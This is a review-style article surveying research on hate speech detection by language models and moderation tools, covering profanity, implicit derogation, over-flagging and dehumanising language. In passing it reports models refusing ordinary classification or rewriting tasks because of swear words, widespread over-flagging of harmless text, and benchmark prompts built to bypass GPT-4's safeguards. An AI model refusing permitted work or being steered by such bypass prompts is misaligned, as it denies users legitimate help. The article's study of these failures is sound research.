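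People swear to add emphasis ("you almost blew my fucking mind there"), to vent pain or frustration ("Shit, I forgot my keys"), to celebrate ("LETS FUCKING GOOOOO"), and to joke with people they like ("YOU STOLE MY GODDAMN COMMENT!", followed by a heart). The sentence about the keys comes from HateCheck. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, found the other three among comments that human labellers had wrongly marked as angry, a mistake that models trained on such labels also learn. The company blamed labellers who lacked the language skills and context to recognise the tone.

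People also swear to insult each other, and a few obscene words are slurs because they target a group. The slurs for Muslims in HateCheck, for example, include a compound ending in "fucker".

### Four hard cases

Ye and colleagues give "The fucking train is late again" as an example of benign profanity. The speaker is angry only at a train. HateCheck treats even outright abuse of objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", as harmless.

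An obscenity can also strengthen a compliment. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a GPT-4 text that called women "f\*cking amazing at multitasking". Human annotators labelled it harmless, but OpenAI's moderation service classified it as hate. Some readers may dislike the generalisation about women, but they would object just as much if the text said "really amazing". Praise that contains a slur is harder to judge than praise that contains only an obscenity.

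Swearing does not turn abuse of an individual into hate speech. "You make me fucking sick" is ruder than "You make me sick", but neither attacks anyone for belonging to a group. A platform may remove both as harassment, under a different rule. Models often fail to make this distinction even without swearing. For a bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) gave Llama 3 8B seven definitions of hate speech in turn. The model correctly classified only 15% to 45% of HateCheck's sentences abusing individuals, depending on the definition. It did worst with a definition based on Croatian criminal law, which covers only public incitement to violence or hatred against protected groups and so gives little reason to flag a personal insult. The model seems to have flagged hostility in general.

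Swearing also occurs in real hate speech. "These immigrants should shut the fuck up once and for all" would still tell a whole group to be silent without "the fuck". But HateCheck also has sentences of the form "Fuck all [group]", in which the obscenity is the verb and removing it removes the attack. A model therefore has to work out each swear word's function in the sentence and its target, if any, rather than ignore swear words altogether.

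### Hate rules and profanity rules

Whether a flag on harmless swearing is an error depends on the rule being enforced. A children's site may ban obscenities altogether, so a filter that removes a commuter's profane complaint about a train is working correctly. The same flag is a false positive under a rule against hate speech. A site that enforces both rules needs a separate verdict for each, because moderators cannot tell from a single flag whether a post is hateful or merely profane. Perspective makes this possible by scoring profanity and identity attack separately.

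Models often confuse the two rules when the prompt doesn't define hate speech. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) showed four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 20,620 tweets and asked of each, "Is this text hate speech?" Davidson and colleagues' coders had labelled every tweet either hateful or merely offensive. Each prompt also told the model to adopt one of 16 personality types. With most personalities, the models often disagreed with the human labels on more than 70% of the tweets.

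Only 1,430 of those tweets (7%) were labeled "hateful". Even if a model misjudged all of them, a disagreement rate of 70% would mean that it also called at least 63% of all the tweets hateful when they were labeled offensive. Obscenities did not necessarily cause these disagreements, since many of the tweets contain slurs and the personalities may have distorted the answers.

People also apply the term "hate speech" too broadly. Yuan and colleagues showed 20 of the tweets, half of them labelled hateful, to 293 students and university staff. In five of the 16 personality types, respondents called more than 60% of these tweets hate speech on average.

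### Results before 2026

Röttger and colleagues tested four systems in December 2020 and January 2021 on 100 sentences containing harmless swearing, and each system classified 98% to 100% of them correctly. SiftNinja did so by flagging almost nothing, and it caught only 1.4% of the hateful sentences containing profanity. The other three systems also caught most of the hateful ones. Perspective's identity attack score, with a cutoff of 0.5, correctly classified 98% of the harmless sentences and all of the hateful ones. Two versions of BERT correctly classified about 99% and 100% of the harmless sentences, and about 83% and 73% of the hateful ones. The researchers had fine-tuned both versions on tweets, counting those that were offensive but not hateful as non-hateful.

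The same systems mostly failed on reclaimed slurs, with accuracies between 18.5% and 39.5%. So in 2020, slurs were a much bigger problem than obscenities. But Röttger and colleagues wrote the sentences with harmless obscenities individually, about things like lost keys, instead of using their templates for naming groups. The test therefore provides little evidence about sentences that both swear and mention a protected group.

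Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, asked sixteen language models whether posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus were offensive, and most had F1 scores below 0.6. They found that the models relied too much on profane words and failed to recognise offensive stereotypes. Falcon-40B refused to answer a question about one post because it contained profanity. These models are now old, and swearing is more relevant to whether a post is offensive than to whether it is hateful.

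### Three edits to HateCheck

Ye and colleagues published a more direct test in March 2026. They changed only the profanity in HateCheck's sentences and checked whether the verdicts changed. They tested Perspective, the guard model Llama Guard 3, and four general language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B (8B means 8 billion parameters). They tested the general models once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer.

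The researchers divided HateCheck into four cells according to hatefulness and profanity, but the table that defines the cells appears to be misprinted. It lists HateCheck's tests for hateful slurs and hateful profanity under "harmless, no profanity", and three of the four definitions seem to be in the wrong rows. The version below fits the paper's text, and the number of sentences in each cell follows from HateCheck's own counts.

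| Cell | Definition as printed | Likely definition | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, no profanity | All other hateful tests | All other hateful tests | 2,279 |
| Hateful, profanity | Harmless profanity | Hateful slurs and hateful profanity | 284 |
| Harmless, no profanity | Hateful slurs and hateful profanity | All other harmless tests | 1,065 |
| Harmless, profanity | All harmless tests | Harmless profanity | 100 |

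Ye and colleagues edited sentences in three ways. They replaced a profane word with either a blank mask ("The \_\_\_ train is late again") or a tag that hides the word but marks it as profane ("The [profanity] train is late again"). They also added an obscenity to the end of a clean sentence ("Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve. Fuck."). The paper presents the results as bar charts, which show the direction of each change more clearly than its exact size.

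| Edit | Effect on hateful sentences | Effect on harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Accuracy fell for every system, most of all for Perspective | Accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100% |
| Tag | Accuracy fell much less, and sometimes rose slightly | Larger models did better with reasoning; smaller models did worse with or without it |
| Added obscenity | Little change for the language models | Accuracy fell sharply, especially for larger models |

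Llama Guard 3 was less affected than the other systems by masking and added obscenities. It was the most accurate on unedited harmless profanity and on clean, harmless sentences with an obscenity added. Ye and colleagues credit its training for safety tasks. It apparently does not handle slurs as well, since it flagged many reclaimed ones in Chance and Chang's audit.

### Did the edits change the right answer?

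Ye and colleagues conclude that models use profanity as a shortcut for detecting hate. This follows only if the correct label stays the same after the edit, which is a safe assumption for only some sentences.

The best evidence comes from masking the profanity in the 100 harmless sentences. Hardly any word that fits the gap in "The \_\_\_ train is late again" would turn the sentence into an attack on a protected group. If a model flags the original but not the masked version, the profanity almost certainly caused the flag.

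Masking is much less informative for hateful sentences, because 144 of the 284 contain slurs. HateCheck's templates include "You are just a [slur] to me". If a mask hides the slur, the missing word could be "friend", so a perfect moderator would no longer call the sentence hateful. The experiment would count that as an error. Similarly, "\_\_\_ all immigrants" could be a welcoming sentence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can change the correct label, but they report no human labels for the edited sentences. They also do not report results for slurs and obscenities separately. Results for masked obscenities would have been more useful, because a sentence like "These immigrants should shut the \_\_\_ up once and for all" is still hateful.

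Tags create the opposite problem because they can remove the reference to a protected group. "You are just a [profanity] to me" is still an insult, but under HateCheck's definition it is abuse of an individual, not hate speech. A model that calls it hateful is still scored as correct. Accuracy may have held up better with tags partly because the models treat insults in general as hate.

An added obscenity can change how a sentence about a group reads. HateCheck's harmless sentences include neutral ones such as "I live with two Muslims". Adding "Fuck." makes it sound as though living with Muslims is the problem. These neutral sentences make up 126 of the 1,065 in the cell, so even if models flagged all of them after the edit, accuracy would fall by only 12 percentage points. Ye and colleagues could have measured this effect by asking people to relabel the edited sentences. They could also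 have added a clean exclamation such as "Ugh" to the same sentences to see whether models react to the obscenity or to any sign of displeasure.

Adding obscenities to hateful sentences has little effect because a model can already flag many of them without the profanity. Only 140 of the 2,279 hateful sentences without profanity are in HateCheck's test for implicit derogation, and many of the others are as blunt as "I hate immigrants". HateCheck therefore also provides only weak support for the paper's claim that models miss subtle hate.

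Slurs are also sorted inconsistently into the cells. Under the likely definitions, hateful slurs count as profanity, but 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs are in the cell for harmless sentences without profanity. Some of the errors the researchers attribute to profanity may therefore be errors in classifying slurs.

### Model size and reasoning

Ye and colleagues report that larger models were more easily misled by added obscenities, and that reasoning helped the larger models but often made the smaller ones worse. The evidence about size is limited because only the two Qwen models allow a comparison within one family. Fourteen billion parameters is also still small, so the results do not show how today's much larger models behave.

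The test of reasoning used a flawed prompt that told the models to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful. This may have drawn attention to the words that the researchers suspected of misleading the models. A prompt that first asked whom the text attacks would have tested reasoning more fairly.

Telling a model to disregard profanity may not be enough. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes models that were explicitly told to grade answers only on content, not tone, but were still biased against answers that contained profanity.

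### Swearing about groups in other languages

HateCheck's harmless profanity seldom concerns protected groups, so Ye and colleagues also used REACT, which Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*. For REACT, people fluent in each language gathered positive, neutral and hateful sentences about particular groups, both with and without profanity. Most sentences came from social media, forums and news sites, but the collectors also wrote some themselves and revised others drafted by AI tools.

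The 2026 test covered Russian sentences about LGBTQ people and Ukrainian war victims, Ukrainian sentences about Russians and Russian speakers, and Afrikaans sentences about LGBTQ people. The table gives average accuracy with a plain prompt and no examples. The first row shows how often pairs of human annotators agreed.

| | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profanity |
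|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | 92% | 95% | 96% | 86% |
| Perspective | 13% | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64% | 80% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 90% | 97% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 97% | 83% |

The five language models flagged 2% to 3% of harmless sentences without profanity but 8% to 23% of harmless sentences with it. They also caught more hate when it came with profanity. The profane and clean sentences are different sentences rather than edited versions of the same ones, so they may differ in other ways, but the comparison did not require changing any sentence's meaning. Perspective, which does not support Afrikaans, did well on harmless profanity only because it flagged so little, and it missed 87% of the hate expressed without profanity.

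Annotators agreed least about harmless profanity, so some of the models' apparent errors on it may be reasonable disagreements. The models fell further short on hateful sentences without profanity, where even the best model was 15 points below the human agreement rate.

On REACT, Llama Guard 3 loses its advantage and ties with Qwen 3 14B for the lowest accuracy on harmless profanity. The Afrikaans sentences lower its average, but they are weak evidence because there seem to have been only 14 of them, as every system's score on them is a multiple of one fourteenth. Without them, Llama Guard 3 would average about 83%, still behind Llama 3.1 (96%), Qwen 3 8B (89%) and Gemma 3 (87%). Its robustness on HateCheck may therefore be limited to English, or to swearing that has nothing to do with a group.

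REACT also suggests that reasoning changed how readily the models flagged text more than how well they distinguished hateful text from harmless text. Gemma 3 became more lenient with reasoning. Its accuracy on harmless profanity rose from 83% to 89%, but the share of hateful sentences it caught fell from 77% to 53% for those without profanity and from 96% to 73% for those with it. Llama 3.1 became stricter, catching more hate of both kinds but also flagging more harmless swearing.

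Giving the models a few labelled examples mostly made them stricter too. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 64% to 85% on clean hate but fell from 88% to 72% on harmless profanity. Qwen 3 14B was an exception. It improved from 74% to 80% on clean hate and from 77% to 88% on harmless profanity, so a model can reduce both kinds of error at once.

### Profane compliments from GPT-4

Shen and colleagues tested eight hate speech detectors on text written by language models instead of people. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to say something good, neutral or bad about 34 identity groups. Three of the researchers labelled the answers, which left 7,838 usable texts, 4,197 of them harmless.

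Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly left 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts unflagged, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. The researchers used Perspective's identity attack score, so the errors do not come from treating a toxicity score as a measure of hate.

These figures do not show how much GPT-4 normally swore, because two of every three requests included a prompt that was meant to bypass the model's safeguards and also told it to use a lot of profanity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. The finding is more useful as evidence about detectors, because it shows what can happen when swearing increases in harmless text about groups.

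Shen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to profanity, but GPT-4's texts were also less readable and used a more varied vocabulary. Suppose profanity explained the whole decline, so that Perspective was equally accurate on both models' clean texts and equally accurate on both models' profane texts. By a rough calculation from the two overall accuracies, Perspective would then have to pass about 98% of the clean harmless texts and flag nearly all of the profane ones. That is possible, but extreme enough to suggest that other differences mattered too. Separate accuracy figures for GPT-4's clean and profane texts would show whether they did.

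Not every detector had this problem. Perspective's F1 score for hateful and harmless texts combined fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.621 on GPT-4's, and that of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.905 to 0.658. But the score of TweetHate, a detector trained on 13 collections of tweets, fell only from 0.840 to 0.824.

In another test, Shen and colleagues replaced the words in 1,000 texts one at a time and measured how much each replacement changed the detectors' scores. The 15 most influential words for each of Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate included no obscenities and were mostly identity terms such as "gay" and unflattering words such as "inferior". The method may understate the effect of swearing, because a text with three obscenities still contains two after one is replaced.

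Swearing also only partly explains another kind of error, in which language models refuse to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive words. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that swear words appeared in about half of the refused posts from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and about 20% of those from HateXplain. The paper concludes that swearing matters less than how toxic a post's meaning is. But these percentages alone cannot show whether swearing makes a refusal more likely, because we would also need to know how many of the posts the models agreed to rewrite contained swear words. There is clearer evidence that models can flag harmless text that contains no offensive words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of GPT-4o's false positives in its test were of this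 kind.

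## Implicit derogation: hostility without hostile words

A sentence can be explicitly hateful without slurs or profanity. "I hate immigrants" contains neither, but it states its hostility outright. Implicit derogation leaves the reader to infer the hostility. ElSherief and colleagues describe implicit hate speech as coded or indirect, and note that it gives extremist groups plausible deniability. Anyone accused of hatred can point out that the words themselves are harmless.

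### The main forms

ElSherief and colleagues sort implicit hate into six categories: stereotypes and misinformation, irony, inferiority, white grievance, threats, and incitement. The table omits incitement and adds insinuation and euphemism, which are ways of wording an attack and can occur in any category. The examples of irony, inferiority, grievance and threat come from their paper, and the other three are invented.

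| Form | Example | What the reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "Of course he haggled over the bill, he's Jewish." | Jews are greedy |
| Insinuation | "Funny how the thefts began the week the Roma family moved in." | The family are thieves because they are Roma |
| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | Disney prefers foreigners, who don't deserve the jobs |
| Claimed inferiority | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." | Other people make places worse |
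| Grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist." | White people are the real victims of racism |
| Veiled threat | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." | Non-white people should lose rights and opportunities |
| Euphemism | "Muslims would be happier if we helped them go home." | Muslims should be expelled |

Incitement includes praise for hate groups and their ideas, as in "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" This sentence does not mention the people it threatens, so a reader has to know what the Nazis did, and to whom, to recognize the threat.

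Some forms are much more common than others, at least among the American hate groups whose tweets make up most of the corpus. In the first 4,153 tweets that ElSherief and colleagues categorised, grievance accounted for 35%, incitement for 28%, stereotypes for 25%, irony for 3% and threats for 1%.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to separate implicit hate from harmless posts. It missed 36% of the incitement, 30% of the grievance and 23% of the stereotypes, but only 12% of the inferiority claims, 9% of the irony and 6% of the threats. This ranking probably reflects how the data was collected more than how hard each form is to detect. Inferiority, irony and threats were rare, so the researchers had used an earlier BERT classifier to find more examples of them. They acknowledge that posts one BERT model can find are likely to be easy for another.

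### How a reader reaches the hostile meaning

One tweet in the corpus tells someone they are fine in a white-majority country, then adds: "how is mexico doing these days? people come here because you couldn't build it." An annotator summarised the implied message as "mexicans are incompetent". No word in the tweet means "incompetent", so the reader has to infer it.

1. **Identify the group.** The tweet mentions Mexico but not Mexicans. The reader works out that "you" is a Mexican person, and that the writer is treating this person as a representative of all Mexicans, because nobody builds a country alone. A model that fails here may take the tweet as criticism of the Mexican government.
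2. **Supply the stereotype.** "It" refers to nothing earlier in the sentence. The reader has to fill in something like "a prosperous country", and then add the assumption that countries prosper when their people are capable. Without that assumption, the tweet only observes that people move to richer countries.
3. **Infer the writer's attitude.** The question about Mexico is not a request for news. The writer is mocking the other person and believes what the tweet implies. If the same words appeared in quotation marks, followed by "a stranger said this to my mother today", the group and the stereotype would be unchanged but the post would be a complaint about racism.

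At the last step, a model may detect the group and the stereotype but wrongly classify the post as a neutral opinion, or it may wrongly classify every post that mentions them together as hostile.

ElSherief and colleagues tested part of this process by training GPT-2, an early language model, to generate the target and implied message of each post. They scored how closely its wording matched the annotators' wording. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the best scores were 83.9 for the target and 75.3 for the message. For the tweet about Mexico, GPT-2 generated "mexican people do not build things", which is closer to the tweet's literal words than the annotator's summary is. The test did not cover the writer's attitude, because every post was hateful.

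Results for Persian show a similar difficulty in identifying the group. *ParsHate* (2026) labels posts for both hate and its target, and tests a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for the task. In 83% of its errors on implicit hate, the model labelled the post harmless. In another 12%, it detected hate but assigned the wrong target, usually politics.

### Neighbouring cases

**Harsh political opinion.** "The government should admit fewer immigrants" is a position on policy that people can hold for reasons unrelated to any group's character, whereas "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" selects people by race. Political opinion is harder to distinguish from derogation when it concerns a state closely associated with a protected group. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, describe a post saying that weapons made in Israel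 "are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing". All eight models they tested called it antisemitic. The human label was "not antisemitic", since the post accuses a state and uses no stereotype about Jews.

A post about discrimination has to mention the group and often the hostility too. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Kim and Lee, 2025) gives the example "hindus sikhs in afghanistan feel neglected discriminated", which is labelled harmless. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) reports that language models sorting tweets about British politics overused the label "sexist" and often failed to recognise posts that opposed sexism.

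**Jokes within a group.** "We Irish have never left a pub before closing time" is affectionate from an Irish writer but a stereotype from an English writer pretending to be Irish. As with reclaimed slurs, the right moderation decision depends on who wrote the text, and the text alone may not reveal that.

**Coded terms.** Some expressions have a hostile meaning that only certain readers know. ElSherief and colleagues list the hashtag #WPWW, which stands for "white pride world wide", and triple parentheses around a word, as in "(((they)))", which mark the people referred to as Jews. Unlike with an insinuation, readers cannot work out the meaning of a coded term from general knowledge and careful reasoning. Once moderators know the term, a word list can catch it, at least until its users adopt another. Coded symbols appeared in 15 of 100 hateful posts that the BERT model missed.

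### Are the labels right?

People may reasonably disagree about whether a post is hostile when it contains no hostile words. Some of a model's apparent errors could therefore be errors in the labels.

Good evidence supports this objection. Three workers judged each tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus and agreed unanimously on only 45.6% of them. Trained research assistants then re-examined the 4,909 tweets that the workers had labelled implicit hate and rejected 756 (15%) as not hateful. Kim and Lee mention the post "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which is labelled hateful in the corpus. Their model's output described it as a personal opinion that promoted no discrimination, and many people would agree. The tweet about Disney could likewise be an ordinary complaint about outsourcing. ElSherief and colleagues interpret it as an attack on non-white people partly because of the hate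 group it came from.

Models also sometimes flag a post as hateful when the dataset labels it harmless. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes one such post, which blames a particular group for a "white-guilt concept that's ravaging western-societies". The model was arguably right to flag it.

The boundary between implicit and explicit hate is uncertain. In a master's thesis, Im (2025) found that the language model Qwen often classified posts labelled "implicit hate" as explicit because they contained highly aggressive language or incited violence.

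Models also fail on sentences that people find easy. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They compared how well the systems and individual native speakers separated implicit derogation from harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech and neutral mentions of a group. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful sentences and the accuracy on harmless ones.

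The native speakers scored between 0.85 and 0.99 in every language except French, where they scored 0.70. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where annotators had labeled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. Disputed labels can therefore explain the French results, but not most of the others.

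Sentences that depend on context remained difficult under all seven definitions of hate speech Dragomir tested, so changing the definition does not remove the problem either.

This reply is limited because HateCheck's sentences are simpler and clearer than many real posts. The results show that models do make mistakes about implicit derogation, but they don't establish whether a particular tweet about refugees is hateful. Error rates on real posts, including most of the rates below, reflect mistakes by both models and annotators.

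### Early results: too much sensitivity

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on the Implicit Hate Corpus, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen. They removed every text containing profanity and balanced each test set so that half the texts were hateful. Each prompt included six labelled examples.

The table shows results for 1,200 posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus, using a prompt for a plain "yes" or "no" answer. The share of harmless posts flagged is calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

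| Model | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 46% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17% | 61% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and Mixtral were oversensitive to certain groups and topics. The harmless texts included the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime against black women and expresses no hostility towards them. The models made this error less often on ToxiGen, and the researchers point out that its harmless sentences are blander. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. A stronger test would have kept each headline the same and changed only the group. The experiment does rule out swearing as the cause.

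The wording of the question also affected the results. When the prompt limited Mixtral to the answers "A: Yes" and "B: No", it classified every post from the Social Bias Inference Corpus as hateful. With the same prompt, it detected only 16% of ToxiGen's toxic sentences and flagged none of the harmless ones. If Mixtral were classifying the texts by their meaning alone, its results would not differ this much between datasets, so these figures partly measure its response to the format.

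To send uncertain cases to human moderators, a platform needs a reliable measure of the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested three: asking the model for a percentage, checking whether it gave the same answer to different prompts, and reading the probability it assigned to its answer. Each method produced scores in a narrow range, whether the dataset was easy or hard. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, even the best method for GPT-3.5 gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one only about two-thirds of the time (an AUC of 0.67).

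### Explicit and implicit hate compared

Zhang and colleagues did not test explicit hate, so their results cannot show whether implicit hate is harder to detect. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, report results for explicit and implicit hate separately for three open models. The table gives their results for single posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus, again with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. The last column is calculated from their figures.

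| Model | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 12% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 11% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 31% | 30% |

Every model missed implicit hate more often than explicit hate. The same was true on two other datasets, one of offensive language and one of toxic comments. Llama 3 and Mistral appear to be good at finding implicit hate, but they did it by flagging most of the harmless posts too, even though the prompt told them to answer "no" if unsure. Qwen missed more implicit hate but was better overall at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. Kim and Lee obtained similar figures for the same Qwen model, which missed 24% of the hateful posts and flagged 34% of the harmless ones when the prompt contained no examples.

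Ghorbanpour and Fraser mainly tested how well models find harmful sentences scattered through a long text, such as a forum thread. They gave the models numbered lists of randomly chosen sentences, each list 600 to 6,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and asked them to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. They varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50% and repeated each setting 128 times.

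Explicit sentences were again easier to find than implicit ones. Adding harmless sentences made the models miss more of the harmful ones, and harmful sentences near the start were usually the easiest to find. But the long lists also reduced over-flagging. The number of sentences a model selected was close to the number that were harmful, although it often selected the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones. Real threads might give different results, because replies to a post can reveal what it means, whereas the sentences in these lists were unrelated.

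*ParsHate* reports the largest gap between detecting explicit and implicit hate. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 both had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate. On implicit hate, Llama 3 scored 3 and Gemma 3 scored 6. GPT-5 did better, although the published comparison is indirect. Implicit posts made up 22% of the hate that GPT-5 missed, compared with 31% for Llama 3. GPT-5 also flagged harmless metaphors as hate.

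GPT-5 is the newest general-purpose model in any of these studies. None of them tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models still make the errors described here.

### Irony, quotation and antisemitism

Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared language models that have extensive safety training with "uncensored" models that have very little. They also told the models to adopt political personas. The safety-trained models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%, with explicit and implicit hate counted together. This modest difference had looked much larger in their 2025 preprint, which gave 78.7% for the safety-trained models. In the 2026 version, they also caution against attributing the difference to safety training alone.

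Uncensored models changed their answers more readily to suit a persona. Both types of model failed badly on irony, which is another reason to doubt that BERT's 9% miss rate for ironic posts is typical. Both were also overconfident, which matches Zhang and colleagues' results for older models.

Patel and colleagues examined in more detail where models go wrong by giving eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, 11,315 tweets about Jews and Israel. Annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic, following the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition, which many governments use. Critics say the definition threatens free speech because one of its examples of antisemitism is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is racist.

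The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 score of 0.66 when it classified each tweet 30 times and the researchers took the majority answer. On an earlier version of the dataset, with 6,941 tweets, it missed 22% of the antisemitic tweets and flagged 8% of the others. Because antisemitic tweets were a minority, about a third of the tweets it flagged were not antisemitic. The study does not report results for explicit and implicit antisemitism separately.

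All eight models made the same mistake on 260 tweets. Patel and colleagues sorted these tweets by type:

| Type of tweet | Share of the 260 shared errors |
|---|---|
| Offensive tone, language or stereotypes | 28% |
| Quotation or news report | 25% |
| Opinion | 21% |
| Typing errors and unrelated topics | 8% |
| Sarcasm | 6% |
| Religious discussion | 6% |

Most of the false positives involved tone or stereotypes. In one, the writer sarcastically expressed shock that George Soros, a Jewish financier, does not control all Jews. The tweet ridicules a conspiracy theory, but all eight models classified it as antisemitic. Some false positives had nothing to do with Jews. A typing error had turned "likes" into a slur, and some tweets mentioned the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the same slur.

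Most of the false negatives were quotations or news reports. One reported that a French television channel had fired a Palestinian journalist for "exposing Israel's crimes". Annotators labelled it antisemitic, but none of the eight models did. The annotators could look at links, images and replies that the models never received, so their label may rest on something outside the text. Patel and colleagues reviewed the false negatives and agreed with the models' assessment that some could not be judged without more context.

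The researchers also tried a prompt that led the models through five stages of analysis, then removed one stage at a time. Three stages helped every model: looking for sarcasm and criticism, asking whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and considering the writer's attitude to Jews. All three concern whether the person posting the words agrees with them, which the writer of the tweet about Mexico leaves unstated. A reminder to apply the IHRA definition did not help most models and may have made them slightly worse.

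### Why models miss hate and over-flag at the same time

Sabadin and colleagues report both kinds of error for each of their five systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The guard models are two sizes of Qwen3Guard and the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard. The table gives the results in English and Arabic.

| System | English: implicit hate missed | English: harmless flagged | Arabic: implicit hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged |
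|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 61% | 53% | 100% | 4% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42% | 52% | 52% | 44% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15% | 41% | 50% | 43% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9% | 26% | 63% | 29% |
| PolyGuard | 1% | 61% | 16% | 69% |

In English, PolyGuard missed almost no hateful sentences but flagged most of the harmless ones, while the larger Qwen3Guard missed more hateful sentences and flagged far fewer harmless ones. The two models were about equally good at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.84, and differed mainly in their threshold for flagging a sentence. The threshold also matters a lot for the smaller Qwen3Guard, which can label a sentence "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The figures above count only "unsafe" as a flag. When the researchers also counted "controversial", the share of harmless sentences flagged rose to between 78% and 85% in ten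 of the eleven languages.

A cut-off forces a choice between flagging harmless sentences and missing hateful ones only when the two receive similar scores. This can happen if a model bases its scores mainly on the group and the topic. An insinuation about black people and a news report about violence against them both name the group and mention something bad, so such a model would score them about equally. A low cut-off would flag both, and a high one would let both through.

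The word list has no rule for insinuation. Sabadin and colleagues found that it caught implicit hate largely because of identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false positives. The BERT model trained by ElSherief and colleagues also labeled too many posts hateful when they contained words like "Jew" and "Black".

A better model can both miss less hate and flag fewer harmless sentences, as the larger Qwen3Guard did in English compared with the smaller one. Across nine of the languages, the average AUC was 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger. But in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. The larger model missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi. It also flagged only 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, so Hindi would look like its best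 language if only false positives were reported.

These results need some caution. Like WildGuard, these guard models are meant for checking requests to chatbots, not posts about social groups. Each language has only about 20 sentence patterns for implicit derogation, so a few unusual patterns could change the rates noticeably. Sabadin and Harding founded, and Kingston advises, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the paper argues for judging messages by what they do instead of by their vocabulary. But they tested only open systems on public data and have released the results for every sentence, so other researchers can check them.

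## Dehumanising language

Dehumanising language can be explicit hate, using a word such as "vermin" that a word list would catch, or implicit derogation, using no such word. Researchers study it separately because of its links to violence. Comparisons with vermin were prominent in the genocides of Jews in Nazi Germany and Tutsis in Rwanda.

### Animals and machines

Psychologists define dehumanisation as perceiving or treating people as less than human. In 2006 Nick Haslam distinguished two forms. Animalistic dehumanisation denies people traits that separate humans from animals, such as reason, morality and civility. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies them traits that separate humans from machines, such as emotion, warmth and a will of their own.

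*Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025) combines this distinction with the one between explicit and implicit language. In the table, the sentence about childish decisions adapts a survey item used in the paper, and the other examples are invented.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Animalistic | "Refugees are cockroaches." | "Refugees are childish in their decision making." |
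| Mechanistic | "Those people are robots." | "Those people don't mourn their dead the way we do." |

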